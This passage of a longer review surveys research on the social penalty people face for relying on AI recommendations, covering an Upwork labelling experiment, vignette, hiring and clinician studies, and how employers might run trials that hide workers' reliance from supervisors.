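If workers differ mainly in how good their first guesses are, those who rely more on the AI will be less accurate next time, so a penalty makes sense. If they differ mainly in how willing they are to follow the AI, those who rely more on it will be more accurate, so evaluators should have given them extra points.

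Even in the first case, a penalty of 0.36 looks high. When a score is half luck, the best prediction is midway between the worker's own score and the average for people with the same reliance. Expected accuracy falls by about 0.19 points for each point of reliance between the first two workers in the table, so a penalty of about that size would be justified. The justified penalty would be higher if people with poor first guesses are also worse at choosing when to override the AI, which is quite possible.

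Data from the 135 workers who accepted the second job could help show whether the evaluators' penalty was a mistake. One could compare workers who were equally accurate in the first job and check whether those who had relied more on the AI did worse in the second. Almog doesn't report this comparison, so the question remains open.

The answer might not be very precise. With ten images per person, the estimated effect of one point of reliance on later accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.08 points. One point of first-job accuracy predicts only about half a point of later accuracy, so a fully justified penalty of 0.36 would appear as a drop of about 0.18 points. That is just over two standard errors, so the data could probably distinguish a fully justified penalty from a baseless one, but not from a half-justified one.

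### The same work with and without AI

Most other studies of how people judge AI users rely on *vignettes*, short descriptions of an imaginary person in which the researchers change one detail. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people in total. One addresses whether people object to AI in particular or to help of any kind, a question the Upwork experiment left open.

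In that experiment, 1,215 participants read about employees who got help from AI, from a human coworker or from nobody. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other two groups. People therefore seem to judge employees for using AI, not just for needing help. The researchers varied the employee's age, gender and job across 384 descriptions, and none of these made a difference. The "less independent" rating comes closest to the Upwork workers' apparent fear of looking unsure of their own judgment.

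Professionals also judge AI users more harshly even when they can inspect the work. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers a piece of Python code and told them another engineer had written it, either with or without AI. The code was the same, but reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average if they believed AI had helped. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

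According to HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, the reviewers did not think worse of the code itself when a woman had supposedly written it. Gai told the magazine that men's competence ratings did not fall, but the paper's abstract reports only that the penalty was more severe for women. Both statements could be true if the drop for men was too small to distinguish from chance. Gai also said the harshest reviewers were usually senior men who had not adopted AI.

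An observer can reasonably give someone less credit for the same work if they used AI. Suppose that half of all engineers are strong programmers. Working alone, strong programmers write code of a certain quality 90% of the time, and the others do so 50% of the time. With AI, the figures are 95% and 85%. A reviewer who sees code of that quality should put the chance that its author is a strong programmer at 64% if the author worked alone and 53% if AI helped. The second estimate is lower because AI narrows the gap between the two groups, which makes good code weaker evidence of skill even if both groups use AI equally often.

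This argument works for judgments of what someone can do alone. It applies much less to the Upwork evaluators, who had to predict how well people would do with the same AI. It also doesn't explain why the same help should count against a woman more than a man.

The largest penalties come from medicine. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, had 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins read about a physician treating a patient with diabetes. Chance decided whether the physician used no AI, used it to check a decision, or used it as the main tool for making the decision. These were the average ratings:

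| The physician | Clinical skill (1–7) | Competence (1–7) | Patient's experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used no AI | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| Checked a decision with AI | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| Used AI as the main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

Using AI as the main tool lowered skill ratings by about 1.5 standard deviations, and using it as a check lowered them by about 0.6. Using AI as a check is closer to the Upwork task, in which workers answered first and then saw the recommendation, so the smaller figure is the better guide to how colleagues might see a radiologist who reads a scan before consulting her software.

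Yang and colleagues stress that the same clinicians considered AI useful for making accurate assessments. But on average they rated its usefulness at 4.30 out of 7, barely above the midpoint of 4. Many may have thought that AI would not improve the physician's decisions, in which case they would naturally think less of someone who relied on it. Upwork evaluators had much less reason to think this, because they knew that the AI was right 85% of the time and could see each worker's final accuracy.

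The result is also limited because clinicians with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to take part. The invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians and offered no payment, and another 123 people started the survey but did not finish it. Random assignment still keeps the comparison between the three physicians fair.

### Putting money behind the judgment

In a vignette study, participants can call an imaginary employee lazy without consequences for themselves. They may also guess what the vignette is testing, and they know almost nothing about the employee except that he or she uses AI. Researchers have therefore looked for penalties that persist when participants' judgments have consequences for them.

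Reif and colleagues tested this with a hiring task. First, 801 people completed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 then played managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers knew their pay would depend on their candidate's performance. Dolan reports that managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users.

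The two groups of managers can't both have been right. If daily users did better at the task, the first group lost money by avoiding them, and if daily users did worse, the second group lost money by choosing them. If AI use made no difference to performance, neither preference had a basis. So at least some managers were judging by how much a candidate resembled them, or generalizing badly from their own experience. The penalty for heavy AI use can also depend on who evaluates the worker, so a worker's fear of it may be justified with one supervisor but not another.

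Recruiters for a real job provide another test. In *The Impact of AI-assistance on Recruitment Judgment*, Qiu and Wang (2024) advertised a research assistant position at the University of Michigan. They planned to have 250 recruiters, some of them PhD students who had hired assistants before and the rest HR professionals, judge six applicants each. They varied both whether AI had written a cover letter and whether recruiters thought it had. Recruiters were rewarded for ranking applicants in the order of the applicants' later performance on a research task.

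According to Wang's (2025) summary of the results, recruiters rated applicants they considered extremely likely to have used AI 40.6% lower than those they considered extremely unlikely to have used it. This compares the two ends of the scale, so mild suspicion presumably lowers ratings much less. Recruiters rated the suspected applicants' ability lower, but not their effort.

The recruiters were barely better than chance at telling which applicants had used AI, so even if using AI really were a sign of low ability, they would mostly have penalized the wrong people. On Upwork, evaluators saw an exact count of switches, so their penalty fell on the workers who had relied on the AI, though it may have been too large.

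People will also pay to penalize AI users when they don't have to predict how well those users will perform. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, gave 491 people in the UK 40 pence each. They could keep it or spend some of it to reduce the £1 bonus of someone who had correctly counted the emojis in five pictures. Each penny they spent cut the bonus by five pence, and nobody else gained.

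| Pictures on which the person used AI | Share of bonus destroyed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | 36% |

The first row shows that some people destroy a stranger's earnings for no obvious reason, so AI use accounts for about 26 of the 36 percentage points in the bottom row. Destroying 36% of the bonus cost only about 7 pence, and each participant made 13 decisions knowing that only one would count. Participants also saw every level of AI use, which may have encouraged them to scale their punishment to it, although the pattern was similar in the first set of decisions alone.

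These participants could not have been worried about accuracy. Niszczota and Grützner think they objected to people earning a bonus without doing the work. If some Upwork evaluators felt the same way, their payment rule would not have stopped them from acting on it. Getting an 80% accurate partner instead of a 90% accurate one would lower an evaluator's expected pay by at most about 25 cents over ten images. The 0.36 may therefore reflect both a prediction about future accuracy and a dislike of people who had an easier time. If the dislike matters, the penalty should shrink when evaluators have more money at stake.

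### Losing trust without seeming incompetent

A manager can think an employee is capable and still not trust him. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which people disclosed that they had used AI, and trust in them fell every time. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI, investors trusted a firm 18% less, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it.

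Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of *legitimacy*, the sense that someone is doing a job properly. People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate lost less trust, but they still lost some, so doubts about the quality of the work don't seem to explain the whole effect.

A later experiment makes it easier to see how the penalty for using AI differs from a judgment about competence. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann had 94 people imagine working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. The half who saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less than the others did (*d* = 0.46) and rated him as less committed to his job and less authentic. The researchers deliberately left competence out of their explanation, because using AI can make someone look either more capable or too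 dependent. Few readers would conclude that a managing director can't write a letter, so they more likely felt that somebody losing his job deserved one written by a person.

This experiment was small, and the result is only a little over two standard errors from zero. The researchers also didn't vary how committed or authentic the director seemed, so they can't be sure that these impressions caused the loss of trust.

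Distrust of this kind probably explains little of the 0.36, because the Upwork evaluators scored anonymous strangers whom they would rely on only to label ten images. In a real workplace, a supervisor might both doubt the ability of someone who follows the software and trust that person less. Evidence of good work would reduce the doubt about ability but perhaps not the distrust.

The harm may extend beyond ratings. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) finds that people come to see colleagues who work with AI as dependent on it, and help them less.

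### From chatbots to recommendations

Nearly all of these studies concern generative AI, which can write the letter or the code. Observers could be more lenient about an algorithm that recommends an answer, because the worker still makes the decision and an employer can record exactly what the worker and the algorithm each contributed. Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University pooled 13 studies and found that managers marked work down when staff said a chatbot had helped, because they assumed the chatbot had done most of the work. According to The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*, employees could best avoid this by keeping control of the core task and spelling out what they had done themselves.

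But the Upwork evaluators penalized reliance even though they knew exactly how often each worker had switched, so vagueness about the AI's role can't be the only reason for penalties.

The evaluators may instead have been marking people down for bad first guesses, which a count of switches reveals. No one has run the rating exercise with corrections from a human adviser, which would show how much of the penalty is about AI. Reif and colleagues' comparison of help from AI with help from a coworker suggests that some of it is, but their participants read about help in general and saw no record of anyone's mistakes.

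The studies of generative AI also can't provide a figure to compare with 0.36, because estimating λ requires evaluators to see both accuracy and reliance vary. Acar and colleagues kept the code identical, and Niszczota and Grützner included only people with perfect scores. These designs can show that a penalty exists, but not whether an engineer whose AI-assisted code had half as many bugs would be rated higher overall despite it.

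### When the penalty disappears or turns into credit

The penalty for using AI depends heavily on the type of task. In the last experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,006 people judged candidates who regularly used either AI or ordinary tools such as Microsoft Office. The job was either manual, such as writing notes by hand, or digital, such as sending personalized emails. AI users seemed less suitable for the manual job. For the digital job, the penalty disappeared and participants considered AI users slightly more suitable, as Dolan reports. Participants who often used AI themselves were also less likely to call other users lazy. Similarly, the frequent users in Niszczota and Grützner's experiment increased their punishment less as AI use rose.

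Observers can also mark people down for using AI to write personal emails, so usefulness doesn't fully explain the penalty. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people thought less of someone who used AI for a personal message, even if that person finished the message and was honest about the help. They objected far less to using AI to write code or organize schedules. People may see a personalized email to a customer as a practical task, but a message to a friend as a sign of how much the writer cares.

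The evaluators heavily penalized people for relying on an AI that was right 85% of the time to label blurry images, though by this reasoning they should have been lenient. The task is practical, digital and impersonal, and following the AI usually helps. A suitable task therefore doesn't guarantee leniency. Perhaps the evaluators thought the job was to provide the human judgment that the AI lacked.

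Recent studies agree more on whether observers penalize AI use than on whom they penalize most. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* reports a study in which 1,030 people rated advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Participants rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The doctors' demographics made little difference. But Fortune (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged the same AI-assisted résumé more harshly under a woman's name than under a man's. They tended to excuse the man as someone who had needed a bit of help.

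Women therefore seem to be marked down more than men for relying on AI in some settings, including the engineering company that Acar and colleagues studied, but not in others. Women are a minority in engineering and may already have to prove their competence, which could explain the larger penalty there. Reif and colleagues found no such gender difference across many occupations. The Upwork profiles were anonymous, so the exercise can't show whether evaluators would have treated men and women differently.

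*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026), an experimental survey of 1,700 recruiters, found that AI skills help job candidates. Employers could still penalize reliance on AI, because a skill on a résumé indicates what someone can do, while the number of times they switched to the AI's recommendation indicates how often they needed correcting. A recruiter might invite a radiologist who is trained to use diagnostic software, then have doubts about her after learning that she changed a third of her readings to match it.

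## Applying the finding to a workplace

An employer who suspects that staff reject good recommendations to protect their image can test this much as Almog did, by changing only who sees how much staff rely on the AI. The employer first needs to check that staff are under-relying on the algorithm. A low rate of agreement with it isn't enough to show this.

### Should people follow the algorithm more?

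The simplest check uses cases in which workers answered before seeing the recommendation, disagreed with it and kept their answer. Suppose a hospital finds 400 such scans, and later tests show that the software was right on 240, the radiologist on 100 and neither on 60. Following the software every time would have produced 140 more right answers. But suppose 80 of the scans came from a new machine, and the software was right on 20 of those and the radiologists on 50. The hospital should want radiologists to rely on the software more for the other 320 scans and less for these 80.

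The same goes for differences between workers. In the example from Weitzner's model, the worker who is right 90% of the time would become ten percentage points less accurate if ordered to follow the algorithm, which is right 80% of the time.

In many jobs, nobody learns what would have happened if a decision had gone the other way. Grimon and Mills (2025) faced this problem in *Better Together?*, a trial with child protection workers in Colorado. Teams had minutes to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. Access to the scores did not lead teams to investigate more high-scoring children, which looks like under-reliance, but children in the families with visible scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

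Grimon and Mills then estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm to any child whom workers had investigated but the algorithm would not have selected. Although this assumption favored the algorithm, the algorithm alone did no better than workers who could see the score, under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps.

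A likely reason is that the workers knew about the new allegation, while the algorithm used only past records. Under state law, the agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history and a low score. It should not investigate a report about a high-scoring child that doesn't describe abuse or neglect. An agency that treated every departure from the score as an error would have pushed its workers towards worse and sometimes illegal decisions.

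### Who can see reliance?

The next step is to find out who can see how much individual workers rely on the software, and who workers *think* can see it. Almog points out that software leaves a lasting record, while it is hard to tell after a meeting who followed whose advice. But the record can't affect a supervisor's opinion of a worker if the supervisor never opens it. Almog also notes that if the software shows its recommendation immediately, it may take days or even months to tell who relies heavily on it.

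An employer can use an anonymous survey to ask workers who sees their figures and what those people do with them. If radiologists believe that their supervisor studies a monthly report on overrides, but the supervisor has never read one, the hospital has found a problem that is easy to fix. If nobody can see how much workers rely on the algorithm, and the workers know this, fear of making a bad impression is unlikely to explain under-reliance, and the employer should look first at confidence and poor use of information.

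### Running the trial

If supervisors can already see how often each worker relies on the algorithm, the employer can hide this information for a random selection of workers. That is easier to defend than exposing information that used to be private. Both groups should keep the same software, pay and accuracy reports, and know that the system records when they switch answers. The employer should remove the selected workers' figures from the supervisor's screen, because workers may not believe a promise not to look.

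The trial has to measure accuracy as well as reliance, preferably against an outcome that the algorithm was not built to predict. Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which the algorithm's developers did not have. The two measures together are much more informative than reliance alone:

| When supervisors can no longer see reliance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Reliance and accuracy both rise | Workers had been rejecting good recommendations because of visibility |
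| Reliance rises, accuracy stays the same | The rejected recommendations were worth little, or the trial was too small to detect the gain |
| Reliance rises, accuracy falls | Visibility had been holding back over-reliance |
| Reliance falls | Workers had been following the algorithm partly for show, or for cover |
| Neither changes | Image concerns are weak, or workers don't believe that their figures are private |

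Hiding reliance can reduce accuracy because the reliance penalty may offset a worker's excessive trust in the algorithm. Suppose a radiologist overrates her 80% accurate software by ten percentage points and also expects a reliance penalty λ of 0.1. Her cutoff is then 80%, which is optimal. If the hospital hides her reliance, her cutoff rises to 90%, and she starts to follow the software on scans she reads more accurately than it does. In the example with 100 disagreements, she makes 20 more switches and gets one fewer scan right.

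### How many workers?

Almog's standard errors give a rough idea of the size of trial an employer needs. They imply that workers' reliance has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points and their accuracy about 8. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, each of two equal groups needs about

*n* = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / effect)²

| Effect of visibility to detect | Workers per group |
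|---|---|
| 4.3 points of reliance, as on Upwork | 170 |
| 2.7 points of accuracy, as on Upwork | 140 |
| 2.15 points of reliance, half as large | 660 |
| 1.35 points of accuracy, half as large | 550 |
| 0.8 points of accuracy, as for calibrated workers with λ = 0.36 | 1,570 |

An employer with good records can run the trial with fewer workers. Luck caused about half of the variation in accuracy on Upwork, where each worker labelled only 50 images. With 500 cases per worker, the 140 in the table would fall to about 75. Adjusting for how each worker behaved before the trial would reduce it further.

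A single hospital department is still too small to run this trial alone. If its 30 radiologists vary as much as the Upwork workers did, a trial with 15 in each group has a good chance of detecting a difference in reliance only if the difference is at least 14 points, more than three times the Upwork effect. The department would need to join with others, and a null result from its own trial wouldn't show that its radiologists don't care how they look to others.

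### When colleagues talk

*Spillover* occurs when the treatment given to one person changes how someone else behaves. A radiologist whose figures are private may hear that her colleague's go to the supervisor and suspect that hers do too. She may also copy a colleague who has started to override the software more often. In both cases, the private group acts more like the visible one, and the trial underestimates the effect. If reliance falls half as much in the private group as in the visible one, a true effect of 4.3 points is measured as 2.15, and the trial needs 660 workers per group instead of 170.

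Assigning whole teams to one condition prevents much of this. The drawback is that people in the same team tend to behave alike, so ten colleagues provide less information than ten unconnected workers. The standard correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the size of a team and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation that lies between teams. With teams of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the trial needs 1.9 times as many workers, or about 32 teams per group. That is 320 workers, still only half of the 660 that the mixed teams would require.

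Spillover can also occur between cases. In Colorado, the same pool of about 170 workers handled families with and without visible scores, so they may have applied what they learned from one group to the other. Grimon and Mills did, however, keep each family in its original group if someone reported it again. They contrast this with another trial that assigned scores by team and day, in which families with repeated reports became more likely to receive a score at some point. A visibility trial should likewise keep each worker in one condition throughout, because supervisors can't forget figures they have already seen.

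### From half an hour to years

Almog expects image concerns to have larger effects in ordinary jobs than on Upwork. The HR specialist was told to judge only expected accuracy on the same task with the same AI. Most supervisors also care about other qualities, and they often use one task to judge how someone would do at another. A radiologist who hopes to train junior doctors has good reason to show that she can read a scan without software.

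Other differences suggest smaller effects. A supervisor who has worked with the radiologist for years can judge her ability far better from that experience than from a count of switches, and Almog accepts that people may worry less about such signals in long relationships. In Weitzner's model, people should also worry about them less when decisions are frequent. The Upwork specialist saw only two numbers about each worker, so reliance stood out more than it would in an annual review. If the radiologist cares a great deal about her patients, accuracy matters more to her relative to her image, which makes λ smaller.

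Image concerns could do more or less harm in skilled work than they did among the Upwork workers. None of those workers was more accurate than the AI when working alone, whereas some experienced radiologists or judges outperform their software. Weaker workers then have more to gain by imitating the experts' overrides, as in Weitzner's model. But more of the overrides will also be correct, so a given fall in reliance may do less harm.

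The effect on Upwork did not fade over 50 images, but half an hour is too short to tell whether people get used to being watched. Attitudes may also change. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast, the economist Alex Imas predicted that shame about using AI would be short-lived or medium-lived, and that people would come to see AI much as they see calculators. An employer can reasonably treat the Upwork result as a reason to run a trial, but it would be a mistake to assume the same 2.7-point difference in accuracy in a business plan.

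### When workers can hide their use of AI

The software recorded every time an Upwork worker switched to the AI's answer, so anyone who wanted to look independent had to reject it. Someone who drafts a report with a chatbot can instead use the help and deny it. The work may be just as good as it would have been without image concerns, but the employer gets a false picture of how people did it.

This makes surveys of AI use unreliable. According to *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2025), estimates from different surveys differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. The 338 university students in the study reported much more AI use by their peers than by themselves. When asked how often they used AI, their most common answer was at most one day a week, but their typical estimate for a peer was four or five days.

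The University of Chicago's summary treats the follow-up survey, in which students blamed shame, as confirmation that students under-report their AI use to look good. The public broadcaster KQED leaves open the possibility that they overestimate their peers' use instead. KQED's reading is safer, because the students who explained the gap didn't know the true rate of use either. Some students also have a material reason to lie, since their teachers punish AI use.

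Survey questions designed to get honest answers may not solve the problem, because they can confuse people or make the subject seem even more sensitive, as Bursztyn and colleagues warn. Computer records are better, but workers who learn that their employer monitors the company chatbot may switch to a personal account. If recorded use falls but the work is as fast and as good as before, workers are more likely to be hiding their use than to have stopped.

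Two TechRadar articles from November 2026 describe pressure on workers to hide their use of AI and pressure to show it off. Cawley (2026), in *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses*, connects the secrecy to workers' attempts to keep their jobs, which suggests fear for their careers more than embarrassment. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that workers feel pressure to use AI even when it slows them down, and that employees lie about how much it has helped them. The articles are good reasons to look for either behaviour, but they don't establish how common it is in any given firm.

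If both kinds of pressure exist in one workplace, a trial that measures only average reliance can miss them. For example, two radiologists might each disagree with the software on 100 scans. One expects a penalty of 0.1 for following it and switches to its answer 40 times. The other expects an equal reward and switches 80 times. Their average is 60 switches, the same as if nobody were watching, but each gets 83 scans right instead of 84. The employer would see a small loss of accuracy with no change in average reliance, and would need to check whether some workers had come to rely on the software more and others less.

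### Reassuring the evaluator

Almog tested one remedy by assuring the HR specialist that the workers had good records on Upwork and telling one of the two Public groups about this assurance. Almog expected this to undo part of the effect of visibility, but reliance was 0.6 points lower with the reassurance than without it.

This doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The difference between the two Public groups has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the reassurance could plausibly have restored up to 2.4 points of reliance, more than half of the drop caused by visibility.

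Still, there are good reasons why the praise might have failed. The firm vouched for everyone, so the specialist could still tell candidates apart only by their accuracy and their reliance on the algorithm. Workers also often thought the praise had raised the specialist's expectations, which gave them another reason to look independent.

Almog meant the reassurance to imitate a long working relationship, but a sentence from an employer is a poor substitute for years of watching someone work. The result is therefore only weak evidence that image concerns persist among people who know each other well, and stronger evidence that general praise won't remove them. Almog did not test a more specific message, such as a promise that the specialist would ignore switches.

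### Hiding individual reliance

Hiding workers' reliance on the algorithm from evaluators has the strongest evidence, because the experiments tested that change. Accuracy was 2.7 points higher on both Upwork and Prolific when the observer couldn't see reliance. However, the participants whose reliance was hidden had never had it reported. Workers who are used to monthly reports may take longer to believe that the reports have stopped.

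Weitzner considers a stricter version, in which managers can't see the algorithm's predictions at all, and raises three objections:

- The people who maintain the algorithm need to see its predictions.
- The firm learns less about its workers' skill.
- After promising privacy, the firm may be tempted to look anyway.

The loss of information can be large. In the example with the 60% and 90% workers, the manager's estimate of the probability that a worker is highly skilled ranges from 13% to 73% when the manager sees the algorithm's predictions. If only the worker sees them, the estimate is 53% after a correct forecast and 33% after a wrong one. Forecasts improve, but it is harder for the firm to decide whom to promote.

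Hiding only the count of each worker's switches answers the objection about maintenance, because developers can keep the full records as long as they have no part in evaluating workers. The employer will still be tempted to look, and workers who expect it to do so will behave as if their reliance were already visible.

Hiding reliance also weakens oversight. A supervisor who sees only accuracy might think highly of a worker who accepts every recommendation without checking it, until a kind of case comes up that the software gets wrong. One precaution is to give individual records to a quality team with no say over pay or promotion. Another is to include some cases where the employer knows the recommendation is wrong and see who notices. This tests attention directly, without treating frequent overrides as proof of it. The experiments didn't test either precaution, so an employer should try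 them on a small scale first.

Weitzner's other options are less attractive. The firm could withhold the algorithm's prediction until the worker has made a forecast, and let the manager choose between the two. Workers would then forecast honestly, but the manager couldn't tell strong workers from weak ones and would always have to follow the algorithm. Accuracy in the example would be 80%, compared with 79.5% when workers see the prediction first and the 85% that is possible. A guaranteed long-term wage would remove the worker's reason to impress anyone, but such contracts are hard to enforce and may attract less skilled workers.

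### Correcting beliefs about what others think

Before telling workers that supervisors don't mind AI reliance, the employer has to find out whether that is true. It can privately ask supervisors whether they would think less of someone who often follows the software, and ask workers to guess what percentage said yes. If 20% of supervisors say yes and workers guess 60%, publishing the real figure might help.

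Almog discusses this remedy but did not test it. The Upwork workers might have been a poor choice for it because they marked one another down for relying on AI. Publishing how many colleagues use AI can also backfire. If students overestimate their peers' use, the true figure would make a heavy user feel more unusual.

### Encouragement and training

The Colorado trial shows that professionals will consult an algorithm in front of their colleagues. Managers strongly encouraged teams to look at the score but did not require it, and workers faced no professional consequences for ignoring it. Their training used examples to teach them not to base decisions on the score alone. The teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

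Grimon and Mills randomised only access to the score, so their trial can't show what the encouragement or training contributed. Consulting a score in a meeting reveals less about a worker than giving up their own answer does. The teams, usually of four to six people, had to decide unanimously, so no evaluator received a count of each person's switches. The workers also knew that they had information the algorithm lacked. Both features could plausibly ease image concerns, but the trial wasn't designed to test that.

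Encouraging workers to use a tool's recommendations should not turn into setting a target for how often they agree with it. Grimon and Mills found no significant benefit from making workers rely slightly more on the tool's score. Among the highest-scoring children, those whom workers chose not to investigate went on to suffer far more harm than average when workers lacked the tool, but only slightly more when they had it. Workers with the tool were therefore already finding most of the cases that a mandatory rule would have caught.

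The right amount of reliance may differ between workplaces. *Better Together?* found no increase in investigations of high-scoring children. But *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, found that supervisors who received a risk score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell there too.

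Evidence from ordinary offices is only correlational. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) used surveys of more than 30,000 US employees and found that those who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. Clear guidance may encourage use, but frequent users may pay more attention to the guidance. Because employees reported their own use, some of the difference could also come from people exaggerating how much they use AI where managers want to hear that they do.

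Managers may also need a reason to encourage the use of algorithms. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed about 2,000 managers in the US and UK one of three short videos. Evidence that AI raises productivity had no significant effect on average, perhaps because most of the managers were already optimistic. Evidence that AI displaces workers reduced their intention to adopt or promote it by 0.4–0.5 standard deviations. The managers stated these intentions right after a two-minute video, so the effect on what they do may be smaller. But an employer who presents an algorithm as a way to cut staff could easily discourage managers from promoting it.
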